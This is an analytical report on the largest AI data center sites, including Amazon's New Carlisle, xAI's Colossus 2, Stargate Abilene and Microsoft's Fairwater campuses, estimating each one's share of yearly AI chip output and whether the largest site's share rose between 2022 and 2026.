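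The dates are less certain than they look. Because there are no fans to count here, Epoch AI tracks the roofs and generators, and assumes that a building starts running about five months after its roof is complete. On that basis, it estimates that the first seven buildings were operating by 23 June 2025. The first confirmation came in October, when the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. If the seven buildings were not full until then, their share was 2.3 percent rather than 3.3 percent. Similarly, if the March 2026 step had come two weeks later, in the next quarter, the share would have been 3.3 percent rather than 4.0 percent.

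The October 2026 figure is supported by even less evidence. Epoch's latest high-resolution image dates from 3 June, when buildings 17 and 18 had roofs but crews were still installing generators and cooling. Epoch's June data gave 21 June as the opening date for both buildings, but Epoch later delayed that date by four months. If the two buildings still weren't running in late 2026, the site had 686,000 H100e, or 2.1 percent of yearly output.

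Buildings 17 and 18 may also hold a different chip. They add about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with 750 in the older buildings. Epoch uses almost the same ratio for 14 more buildings it expects in 2028, where it assumes Amazon will install Trainium3. It has apparently assumed Trainium3 for buildings 17 and 18 too, although its page lists only Trainium2. Amazon began shipping Trainium3 at the start of 2026, so the chip was available in time for these two buildings.

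The 2028 expansion would bring New Carlisle to 1.75 million H100e and 1,925 megawatts of IT power. That agrees fairly well with Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus*, which reports plans for 30 buildings drawing up to 2.2 gigawatts, including cooling.

### Which chips Amazon was counting

In October 2025 Amazon announced that Project Rainier was fully operational with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. It said the project was spread over multiple data centers in the United States, so the count could cover several sites.

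Amazon's number fits New Carlisle alone much better than it fits all of Project Rainier. The head of AWS said his 500,000 chips were in Indiana, and Converge Digest reports nearly 500,000 in the seven buildings at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's estimate for those buildings works out to about 445,000. Project Rainier also has a large site in Madison, Mississippi, where Epoch AI estimates another 320,000 chips. Together the two sites would have had more than 750,000, far above Amazon's number.

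In the same announcement, Amazon said it expected Claude to be running on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, counting both training and everyday use. This larger figure covers several sites. Epoch's estimates for New Carlisle and Madison at that date add up to about 1.03 million. Treating the million as the size of the Indiana site alone would give a share of 5 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

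The next official count is harder to reconcile with the satellite evidence. In its February 2026 results, Amazon credited Project Rainier with "500,000+" Trainium2 chips, while Epoch estimated about 700,000 at New Carlisle alone. Amazon may have repeated its autumn figure, and "500,000+" could mean a higher number. But if the site had only 500,000 chips at the end of 2025, it had 337,000 H100e, or 2.5 percent of the year's output.

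### From 35 percent to half

At 0.67 H100 equivalents per Trainium2 chip, New Carlisle's 471,000 H100 equivalents come to about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table listed 2 million Trainium2 chips going to Amazon in 2025. On those figures, the site's chips equaled 35 percent of Amazon's Trainium2 supply that year, compared with 3.5 percent of the world's AI chip output.

Epoch's March 2026 correction lowered the 2025 total to about 1.1 million chips, so the same 700,000 chips make up 64 percent of it rather than 35 percent.

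The old percentage was also partly circular. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, the January total was based on the assumption that the two big Rainier sites held perhaps half of all the chips. Dividing one site's chips by that total therefore gives a share that mostly reflects the assumption.

A fairer comparison is with every Trainium2 that Amazon had received, because some of the chips in Indiana may date from 2024.

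| Chips at New Carlisle, end of 2025 | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 2.0 million received in 2025 (January estimate) | 35% |
| 700,000 | 1.1 million received in 2025 (March estimate) | 64% |
| 700,000 | 1.4 million received in 2024 and 2025 | 50% |
| 500,000 (Amazon's count) | 1.4 million | 36% |
| 1,000,000 (top of Epoch's range) | 1.4 million | 71% |

The best estimate of the site's share is half. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the number of chips at the site. Epoch thinks its 2025 total of 1.1 million is accurate to within about 10 percent. Amazon reported a similar number in spring 2026, when it said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months and that over half were Trainium, which means at least 1.05 million. That period ends a few months after Epoch's and includes some Trainium3. The top row of the range for the site looks too high,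 because Amazon's figure of one million was the total for Claude, not for this site alone.

Epoch's estimates for the sites may be too high, or a few months early. They put about 750,000 chips at New Carlisle and Madison by the end of June 2025, as many Trainium2 chips as Epoch thinks Amazon had received in total by then. For late March 2026 they put 1.34 million at the two sites, while Amazon had reported a total of just over 1.4 million in February. Amazon was also using Trainium2 for most of the work on Bedrock, its service for offering AI models to other companies. Some of that work may run at the Rainier sites, and more chips probably arrived in February and March, but the estimates still leave few chips for use elsewhere. If the December step came in early 2026 instead, New Carlisle's share of world output was 2.8 percent at that point.

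Epoch's March correction nearly doubled New Carlisle's share of Trainium2 but raised its share of world output only from 3.4 to 3.5 percent.

### Why one site can hold half of a supplier's chips

Amazon installs Trainium2 chips only in its own data centers and rents them out instead of selling them. It therefore decides where each chip goes, whereas an Nvidia GPU could go to any of hundreds of buyers.

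Amazon also had one customer, Anthropic, that wanted most of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2025 and was its main cloud provider. Epoch AI's rough guess is that Anthropic uses 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. In CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy calls Project Rainier "specific for Anthropic" and says he hopes to offer large clusters to other customers with Trainium3. New Carlisle provided about half of the 1 million or more H100e that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

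Neither reason would be enough if Amazon made as many chips as Nvidia. A year's production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips needs just under one gigawatt of IT power, so all of it would fit on one very large campus. Nvidia sold roughly 8.6 million H100e in 2025, if its 65 percent share of the first nine months held to the end of the year. A site with 64 percent of that would have 5.5 million H100e. At Colossus 2's efficiency, it would need about 4.7 gigawatts, twice the planned size of the largest site that Epoch tracks.

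A high share of one supplier's output is therefore a poor measure of a site's size, because the share depends mostly on how small the supplier is and how few customers it has.

Trainium chips will probably become less concentrated. By mid-2026 Amazon had multi-gigawatt commitments from OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Amazon also plans to sell the chips directly to customers from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Buyers could then install them in their own data centers.

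### What goes wrong with Nvidia's sales as the yardstick

New Carlisle's 471,000 H100e equal 5.5 percent of Nvidia's 2025 output. Nvidia's output is a convenient stand-in for the whole market because its shipments are the best documented, but no Nvidia chips have been reported at the site. The percentage therefore divides Amazon's chips by Nvidia's and is not the site's share of Nvidia's output.

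The comparison makes more sense for a site that uses Nvidia GPUs, such as Colossus 2. But it isn't a valid way to rank Colossus 2 against New Carlisle or a Google campus, because the denominator excludes the chips at those sites.

An Nvidia denominator can also create a trend where there is none. Nvidia supplied 85 percent of the recorded computing power in 2023 and about 64 percent in 2024. Suppose the largest site had exactly 2.5 percent of world output in both years. Measured against Nvidia alone, its share would appear to rise from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. (Some of that jump comes from the gaps in the 2023 data. With the fuller estimate of 1.5 million H100e for that year, the apparent rise is from 3.4 percent.)

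### Chips, computing power or megawatts

The ranking of the largest sites in November 2026 depended on what was counted. Colossus 2 appears twice here because Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site late in the month.

| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power (megawatts) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | more than 1 million | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, early November | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,180 |
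| Colossus 2, late November | 583,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | about 400,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |

Colossus 2 led in computing power all month, while New Carlisle led in IT power until the revision. After that, New Carlisle remained first only in number of chips. It had nearly twice as many as Colossus 2 but only a little over half the computing power. Including each chip's share of server power, a Blackwell GPU needs about 2.4 times as much power as a Trainium2 but has 3.8 times the rated speed.

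In early November, New Carlisle led in IT power but was second to Colossus 2 in total power, which includes cooling. New Carlisle had about 1.24 gigawatts of total power and Colossus 2 had about 1.32. These figures use Epoch AI's default multipliers for converting IT power to total power, which are 1.2 for an Amazon site and 1.4 for a site like Colossus 2. New Carlisle cools its chips mostly with outside air and uses no cooling water from October to March.

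The rankings by electrical power and computing power had differed before. Epoch AI ranks Google's Papillion campus first in electrical power until February 2025, but xAI's Colossus 1 passed it in computing power in September 2024, with 139 megawatts to Papillion's 237. New Carlisle held the electrical power record from June 2025 to June 2026, but Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta passed it in computing power in October 2025, with 370,000 H100e to New Carlisle's 300,000.

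In February 2026 Amazon called Project Rainier, with its more than 500,000 chips, the world's largest operational AI compute cluster. That was very likely true by chip count, but 500,000 Trainium2 chips equal only 337,000 H100e in computing power, less than Epoch's estimates for Fairwater Atlanta or Meta's Prometheus that month. Rainier was the largest by computing power only if it had many more chips than the announced minimum.

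Epoch's estimates come to about $38 million per megawatt at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, so ranking the sites by cost gives the same order as ranking them by IT power. Chip prices differ far more. Epoch cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or roughly $6,000 per H100e, while buyers of Nvidia's B200 pay nearly $15,000 per H100e. The lower price let Amazon accept a chip that does less computing per megawatt.

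A site's share of world output, like its rank, depends on the unit used. AI chips sold in the first nine months of 2025 averaged 1.3 H100e, about twice as much as a Trainium2. New Carlisle's share of 2025 output is 3.5 percent measured in H100e, but would be about 7 percent by number of chips and just under 5 percent by the chips' rated power.

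## Stargate Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater sites

OpenAI uses very large sites whose chips belong to other companies. Oracle, a database and cloud company, owns the chips at Stargate Abilene in Texas. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 1 million H100e in November 2026, or 3.1 percent of yearly output. Oracle filled it over more than a year, using about 1.9 percent of 2025's output and 2.3 percent of 2026's. Microsoft owns the chips at two sites built to a design it calls Fairwater. The one near Atlanta was the largest known site in the world for ten weeks in late 2025, with 2.9 percent of yearly output.

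### One site in a $500 billion program

Abilene is one site in Stargate, which Oracle (2025) describes in a September fact sheet as a $500 billion initiative to build AI infrastructure across the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site cost $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of the $500 billion.

Mixing up the two would badly distort the share. The fact sheet lists Abilene, a possible expansion nearby and three new sites, with a combined capacity of more than 5.5 gigawatts. At Abilene's ratio of computing power to total power, these sites would hold about 4.7 million H100e, or 35 percent of all AI chip output in 2025. Nearly all of that capacity was still only planned. In June 2026, Oracle expected its first deliveries in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, in the first half of 2027, and those in Michigan and Wisconsin in the second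 half.

In September 2025, Oracle and OpenAI announced a potential 600-megawatt expansion near the Abilene site. Epoch AI's June 2026 data list what is apparently the same project as the "Crusoe Abilene Expansion", with Microsoft as both owner and user. It had no chips at that point, and Epoch projected 1.5 million H100e there by November 2027. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, also built the Stargate site, so one could argue for counting the two as one data center with a shared operator, but Epoch lists them separately. Together they would total 2.5 million H100e, more than half of it from chips that Microsoft has yet to install.

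### Eight buildings and 400,000 chips

The plan for Abilene is eight buildings with about 1.2 gigawatts of total power. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* reports up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" in each building. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so the number must refer to single chips. Eight buildings would then hold up to 400,000 chips.

The 400,000 figure could refer to individual GPUs or to modules with two GPUs each. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* treats it as modules, which would mean 800,000 GPUs. Those would need about 1,670 megawatts of IT power, twice what the site has.

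Oracle's delivery figures also imply a total of about 400,000 GPUs. Oracle said on its September 2026 earnings call that it had delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene from June to August, according to quotes in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Over roughly the same period, the share of the site's capacity that had been delivered rose from 42 to 75 percent. If those 131,000 GPUs account for that 33 percent of the site, the whole site would have about 397,000.

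The earlier deliveries are also consistent with a total of 400,000. Converge Digest reported that Oracle had supplied more than 96,000 GPUs by its quarter ending in November 2025. The summer delivery was 1.9 times the spring one, so the spring delivery was about 69,000. These earlier deliveries add up to about 165,000, or 41 percent of 400,000, close to the 42 percent that Oracle gave in June. This implies that hardly any chips arrived between December and February. Few sites of this size have a chip count that can be checked this way from the owner's statements.

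Abilene also comes closer than most sites to being a single cluster. Oracle says it is deploying a network design there that keeps all of a cluster's GPUs within a two-kilometer radius to reduce the delay between them. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at the site, but Oracle did not say how many chips OpenAI used.

### From one building to eight

Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings in May 2024, and Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025. Epoch AI gives the following dates for the rest of the construction.

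| Abilene reached | Buildings | H100e | IT power (megawatts) | Output in the four quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 | 11.6 million | 1.1% |
| December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 | 13.3 million | 1.9% |
| May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 | about 21 million | 2.4% |
| September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 | about 26 million | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 | about 33 million | 3.1% |

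Some of these steps may be dated slightly too early or too late. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) reports that the first two buildings were operating in September 2025, which would double that month's share to 2.2 percent. Epoch counted only one of them because a satellite image from 26 September still showed trucks and construction equipment around the other. Oracle's fact sheet, written three days earlier, also mentions only one operating building.

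In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI described four of Abilene's eight buildings as operational. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were running at the site, enough for just two buildings. According to its changelog, Epoch AI then went back to two and moved buildings 3 and 4 to late May. Even that date looks slightly early, since Oracle had delivered 42 percent of the site by 10 June and four buildings would be 50 percent. Using the 42 percent figure, Abilene's share of yearly AI chip output at that point was 2.0 percent rather than 2.4 percent.

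### What was running in November 2026

On 10 September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, to the customer. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use, which seems reasonable because Oracle owns the chips but not the buildings.

There is less evidence for the last two buildings. In late July all the remaining buildings had roofs, but crews were still fitting them out. In March, building 8 had looked much as building 3 did the previous September, so Epoch reasoned that it would need about seven more months, as building 3 had, which gives early November. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call.

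In June, Converge Digest reported that Oracle expected to deliver another 35 percent of the site within 90 days and the rest in the following quarter, meaning by the end of November. Oracle nearly met the first target, delivering 33 percent in about three months. A November opening is therefore plausible, and a delay of a few weeks would not change the share, which depends only on the quarter. If the last two buildings were not yet running, Abilene had 764,000 H100e in November, or 2.3 percent of yearly output. If they slip into early 2027, the completed site will open with about 2.4 percent.

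Oracle had promised OpenAI that the finished site would be the world's largest "supercluster", and expected to finish it in mid-2026. If all eight buildings had been running at the start of June, Abilene would have been the largest known site until Colossus 2 doubled in the middle of that month. By November, Abilene was well behind the largest site.

### Fairwater Atlanta

The Atlanta site is in Fayetteville, Georgia. QTS, a data center developer, built it. Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, which include GB200s. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the first two buildings were running by 14 October 2025 and the next two by 14 June 2026.

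Epoch originally put the first pair at 370,000 H100e and has since raised that to 388,000. These figures are 2.8 and 2.9 percent of the 13.3 million H100e produced in 2025. The site opened only two weeks into the quarter, and its share of output over the four quarters to September was 3.4 percent.

New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100e that October, so Atlanta led by 29 percent, which is within Epoch's margin of error. Any lead ended on 23 December, when New Carlisle grew to 471,000.

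Microsoft announced the Atlanta site only in November 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI would be one of its biggest customers. By Epoch's dates, the site was the largest AI site in the world and had already been running for about four weeks. A list compiled from company announcements in October would have missed it, and the lists for 2023 may have missed other sites in the same way.

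The second pair of buildings brought the site to 769,000 H100e and 636 megawatts of IT power, or 3.7 percent of yearly output in June 2026. That may have been another record. On the current figures, Atlanta passed New Carlisle on 14 June and lost the lead to Colossus 2 on 15 June, though Epoch's June data had Meta's Prometheus slightly ahead at that point. The dates can be off by months, so Atlanta may have led for months or not at all. By November its share had fallen to 2.3 percent, because the site had not grown since June.

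### Fairwater Wisconsin

The other Fairwater site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is planned to be much larger but was smaller in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* counts a single building there, with 369 megawatts of IT power and 446,000 H100e, as much computing power as three and a half of Abilene's buildings. It started running on 16 April 2026, according to a Microsoft post. At the time it equaled 2.1 percent of yearly output, and by November its share had fallen to 1.3 percent.

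In a satellite image from 26 September 2025, all of the Wisconsin building's cooling equipment and backup generators appeared to be in place, though some construction continued around them. By late January 2026 the building looked complete, but Microsoft's announcements implied that it was not yet fully operational. If Epoch had counted it in September based on the equipment, Wisconsin would have become the world's largest site, with 3.9 percent of yearly output, nearly seven months before the chips were running.

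Epoch lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users of both Fairwater sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* names OpenAI, Microsoft's AI Superintelligence Team and Copilot among the workloads, but does not give each one's share of the chips. The sites are about 700 miles apart, and Microsoft has linked them with a dedicated network so that they can work on one job. In November 2026 they had a combined 1.2 million H100e, more than Abilene and less than Colossus 2.

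### Two years of chips, one year of output

xAI installed the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 within a few months, but Oracle took far longer to fill Abilene. Its first building was running in September 2025 and its last in about November 2026, so no single year's production supplied it. Comparing the chips added in each year with the output of that year gives a better idea of how much of the supply the site took.

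| Year | H100e added at Abilene | World output | Share of that year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 255,000 | 13.3 million | 1.9% |
| 2026 | 764,000 | about 33 million | 2.3% |
| Both years | 1,019,000 | about 47 million | 2.2% |

The chips in the finished Abilene site equal 2.2 percent of combined output for 2025 and 2026. They equal 3.1 percent of 2026 output alone, which is 1.4 times the two-year share, and 7.7 percent of 2025 output alone, which is 3.5 times the two-year share.

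Both factors follow from the growth of the market. Suppose a site takes the same fraction *f* of world output every year, while output grows 2.5-fold a year. After two years, the site holds *f* times the last year's output plus *f* times the output of the year before, which was 0.4 times as large, for a total of 1.4*f* times the last year's output. A third year of building raises this to 1.56*f*, and further years can't raise it above 1.67*f* because the early years contribute so little.

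The share has no such limit if it is calculated from the first year's output. The same site comes to 3.5*f* after two years and 9.75*f* after three. Musk's 2025 announcement for Colossus 2 made this mistake easy, and so did the plan for Abilene. In September 2025, a reader of that plan could have divided the planned total of about 1 million H100e by the 11.6 million sold in the previous four quarters and concluded that Abilene would take 8.8 percent of the world's AI chips. The one building then running had 1.1 percent. A reader who also mistook the 400,000 chips for 800,000 would have reached 17 percent.

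If Oracle needed a quarter to install chips and get them running, those that started up in 2025 came from the four quarters ending in September 2025, and the shares become 2.2 percent for 2025 and 2.9 percent for 2026. The estimate of total 2025 chip output may also be slightly low. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists Nvidia at 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of the total, which implies about 4.5 million for all suppliers. With the corrected Trainium2 count for the first nine months, this brings the year's total to about 13.7 million H100e and lowers every 2025 share by about 3 percent of its value.

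Oracle's deliveries were uneven within each year, too. The 131,000 GPUs that arrived at Abilene between June and August 2026 equal about 331,000 H100e. If world output that summer was 2.5 times that of a year earlier, they made up roughly 3.5 percent of industry sales in those three months. xAI's first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 equaled 7 percent of sales in the quarter when they started running. Oracle built a site ten times as large while taking a smaller share of sales at any one time, partly because it spread the work out but mostly because the market had grown so much.

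The Fairwater sites can be split by year in the same way.

| Site | Share of 2025 output added in 2025 | Share of 2026 output added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | none | 1.3% |
| All three | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Atlanta added almost the same amount of computing power in each year, about 385,000 H100e, but its share of yearly AI chip output fell by more than half. The three sites together took the same share of output in both years, even though they added two and a half times as much computing power in 2026. OpenAI cannot have had all of that computing power, because Microsoft also uses the Fairwater sites itself.

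The Wisconsin site will be an extreme case of phased building if Microsoft completes it as planned. It has more planned power than any other site Epoch AI tracks. Epoch expects it to have 889,000 H100e in February 2027, when a second building opens, and 4.5 million in May 2028, when nine more open. Those nine buildings would provide over 80 percent of the final total. Epoch assumes they will have about twice as much computing power per megawatt as the first two, so most of the site's chips will probably be of a kind that Microsoft could not have bought in 2025.

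The site's 4.5 million H100e would be 14 percent of 2026 output. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year until the site is finished, the share will be about 3.4 percent. If output only doubles each year, it will be 4.8 percent. The completion date is also likely to change. In December 2025 Lee expected Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-size training runs per month by the end of 2027, nearly ten times as many as Atlanta could do then. That implies about 3.6 million H100e. On Epoch's current schedule, the site will have a quarter of that at the end of 2027.

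## Has the largest site's share risen, fallen or stayed level?

The largest known site held about 2.5 percent of yearly AI chip output in September 2024 and about 4.5 percent in November 2026. The largest site's share has therefore probably risen, by roughly 30 percent a year. It may instead have stayed level, because allowing for one poorly documented site in 2024 removes about half of the rise, and measuring the sites by electric power removes all of it. If builders keep to the schedules Epoch AI expects, the share will fall below 3 percent by the autumn of 2027 and partly recover in early 2028.

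### The records since 2022

| Date | Largest known site | H100e | Output in the four quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Microsoft's GPT-4 cluster, Iowa | about 7,900 | 0.28 million | 2.8% |
| End of 2023 | A typical large H100 cluster | 25,000 | 1.29 million | 1.9% |
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 3.94 million | 2.0% |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 3.94 million | 2.5% |
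| Autumn 2024 | Meta's H100 cluster | 129,000 | 3.94 or 5.31 million | 3.3% or 2.4% |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 7.10 million | 2.8% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 9.03 million | 3.3% |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | 13.3 million | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 13.3 million | 3.5% |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 | about 17 million | 4.0% |
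| 14 June 2026 | Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | about 21 million | 3.7% |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | about 21 million | 5.3% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | about 33 million | 4.5% |

The estimates in the top two rows, for 2022 and 2023, are much weaker than the rest. The plausible range is 1.5 to 3.5 percent for 2022 and 1 to 4 percent for 2023, so the apparent drop between them may not be real.

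The table differs from Epoch AI's June 2026 list of records. It uses the later estimates, which remove both of Prometheus's records, and adds Meta's H100 cluster and the size Epoch AI gave for Colossus 2 in late November.

A list of records makes the share look higher than it usually is, because it catches each site on its best day. While output grows 2.5-fold a year, a site that stops growing loses a fifth of its share every quarter and 60 percent in a year. Colossus 1's first 100,000 chips were 2.5 percent of yearly output in September 2024 but only 1.9 percent by December. Taking the largest site at the end of every quarter, whether or not it has just set a record, gives a fairer series:

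| | March | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 2026 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

A trend line through these ten shares rises about 1.4-fold a year, but the rise is uneven. All six shares from 2024 and 2025 are between 2.4 and 3.5 percent, and all four from 2026 are at least 4 percent. The share has no clear direction within 2026.

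The output figures for 2026 are extrapolations, so the whole rise in the largest site's share could be an error if the industry sold more chips that year than assumed. Colossus 2 would have had only 3.5 percent in November, the same share as New Carlisle eleven months earlier, if 2026 output were about 42 million H100e instead of 33 million. An output of 42 million would be 3.1 times that of 2025.

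The available evidence points to slower growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter ending in April suggests its output had only about doubled. If world output also doubled in 2026, Colossus 2's share was 5.5 percent.

### Growth of the record against growth of sales

Comparing growth rates uses all the records, not just the first and last. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the records from August 2024 to May 2026 and found that the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. An exponential fit to the updated list gives 3.4-fold a year, whether or not Meta's cluster is included.

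AI chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024, and Epoch AI estimates the rate at 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the largest site's 3.3-fold yearly growth by 2.5 gives about 1.3, so its share rose by about a third each year.

The trend is based on only about ten records, and the size and date of each are uncertain. To test the effect of these errors, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, it randomly varied the size and opening date of every site in the database in line with its margins of error, found the largest site at each point in time, and fitted a new trend. The fitted growth rate was 2.3-fold a year at the 5th percentile and 5.1-fold at the 95th.

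With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the share shrinks by 8 percent a year at the low end of that range and doubles every year at the high end. If the simulated growth rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one in ten is below 2.5, so there is about a one-in-ten chance that the share didn't rise. The growth rate of sales is also uncertain. If it has the same relative error as Epoch AI's estimate from January, that chance increases to about one in eight.

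One in eight is probably too low, because Epoch AI calls its range illustrative rather than a true confidence interval, and the simulations can't account for sites missing from the database. Sites are more likely to be missing from the early part of the series, which would make the early share look too small and the later rise too steep.

Giving the record to the site with the highest estimate can also exaggerate growth, because errors that make a site look too large or too early are more likely to enter the list than errors in the other direction. The two records that Prometheus lost are examples. The chance of such an error rises with the number of large sites, which has grown. In late November 2026, three sites had between 769,000 and 818,000 H100e. The current record is less exposed to this problem because xAI has disclosed the chips behind most of it.

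### Why 2023 changes the answer

In early 2026, this comparison would have suggested that the share was level. In January, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown 3.3-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. The later estimate for the largest site gives the same growth rate.

But the two trends cover different periods. The sales trend starts in early 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023, while the trend in records starts in August 2024.

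Epoch AI's January figure of 3.3-fold growth a year may also be too low for the period it covers. A trend fitted only to the complete quarters in Epoch AI's table, from early 2022 to September 2025, rises 3.9-fold a year. Adding the fourth quarter of 2025, for which the table then had only partial data, lowers this to 3.4-fold. The January figure is close to this lower result, which suggests that Epoch AI's fit included the partial quarter. With 3.9-fold growth in sales, the same mismatched comparison would have shown the share falling.

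The newer rate of 2.5-fold is better supported. Voronoi's sales by supplier for the full fourth quarter of 2025 add up to 4.5 million H100e. A trend fitted to the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025, using that total for the last quarter, rises 2.6-fold a year.

To remove the mismatch, the following table compares the largest site at the end of each calendar year with that year's output.

| Year | Growth of the largest site | Growth of yearly output | Change in share |
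|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold | −31% |
| 2024 | 5.2-fold | 4.1-fold | +25% |
| 2025 | 3.7-fold | 2.5-fold | +46% |
| 2026 | 3.1-fold | 2.5-fold | +25% |

The largest site grew more slowly than yearly chip output in 2023 and faster in every year since. Its growth has slowed since 2024, but so has the growth of output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025, which is slightly faster than output because the estimate allows three months for installation. Using that figure would reduce the increase in the largest site's share that year from 46 to 35 percent.

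Over all four years, the share rose by about 12 percent a year, from 2.8 percent in 2022 to 4.5 percent in November 2026. This rate is uncertain because the size of the GPT-4 cluster is not known exactly and the 2022 sales data have gaps. The yearly rise would be 6 percent if the 2022 share was 3.5 percent, and 31 percent if it was 1.5 percent. Even the highest plausible share for 2022 is below the estimate for November 2026.

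In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year, and that their cost had doubled every 13 months. The data, from Pilz and colleagues, covered 2019 to 2025. No one has comparable estimates of world chip sales before 2022, so the largest site's share can't be calculated for the earlier years.

Recent record sites have grown much faster than this older trend of 2.5-fold a year, so comparing the trend with the recent growth of sales, which is also 2.5-fold, would repeat the January mistake. If the largest site had started at the size of the GPT-4 cluster and grown 2.5-fold a year, it would have had about 123,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 0.9 percent of that year's output. New Carlisle had almost four times as much.

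### How much depends on the method

How much the largest site's share rose depends on the sales window, starting point and unit used, and in one case the share fell. Each row below compares a share from August or September 2024 with one from November 2026.

| Method | 2024 | November 2026 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four quarters ending with the opening | 2.5% | 4.5% | +29% |
| Calendar year in which the site opened | 1.9% | 4.5% | +47% |
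| Sales window one quarter earlier | 3.4% | 5.7% | +26% |
| Window one quarter earlier in 2024 only | 3.4% | 4.5% | +14% |
| Nvidia's output only | 3.9% | 6.9% to 8.3% | +28% to +39% |
| Meta's cluster as the starting point | 3.3% | 4.5% | +15% |
| IT power instead of H100e | 4.4% | about 3.9% | −5% |

Measuring each record against its calendar year's output exaggerates the rise here, because the 2024 record came almost four months before the end of its year and the latest one came only about a month before the end of its year. By this method, New Carlisle's March 2026 expansion would equal only 2.1 percent of the year's output, half its normal share. Comparing the largest site at the end of each year avoids this problem, as in the table of yearly growth.

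**A delay between sale and operation** affects the trend only if its length changed, as CoreWeave's did in 2025. If installation at record sites also became faster, the sales window should be a quarter earlier for 2024 but not for 2026, which halves the yearly rise in the largest site's share. The evidence for a quarter's delay at Colossus 1 is mixed. xAI worked unusually fast, but its chips may have spent time at a server maker before they arrived in Memphis.

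Nvidia's output was about 2.5 million H100e in the four quarters to September 2024, or 64 percent of the world total. The lower figure for 2026 assumes Nvidia had 65 percent of that year's extrapolated output. The higher figure assumes Nvidia's output doubled from 8.9 million H100e in 2025, as its early 2026 revenue suggests. The largest site's share rises in both cases, and it rises faster if Nvidia lost market share to Google.

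The yearly rise is half as large if Meta's cluster was complete by the end of September 2024. Adding a delay that applies only in 2024 brings the starting share to 4.3 percent, almost the same as in November 2026, so these two plausible corrections are enough to remove the rise. An unknown site with about 176,000 H100e in September 2024 could also remove the rise on its own. Such a site would have needed about 245 megawatts if it used H100s, roughly as much as Google's Papillion campus had.

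### The record in electric power

Based on the power ratings Epoch AI lists, the chips sold in the four quarters to September 2024 were rated at about 3.1 gigawatts in total. Those sold over the next four quarters were rated at 6.8 gigawatts, 2.2 times as much. Multiplying by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 to account for the rest of the server gives about 5.4 and 11.8 gigawatts of IT power.

The IT power of the largest site grew at almost the same rate, from 237 megawatts at Google's Papillion campus in August 2024 to 1,246 megawatts at Colossus 2 in November 2026. A trend through all the power records over that period rises about 2.2-fold a year, doubling every 11 months.

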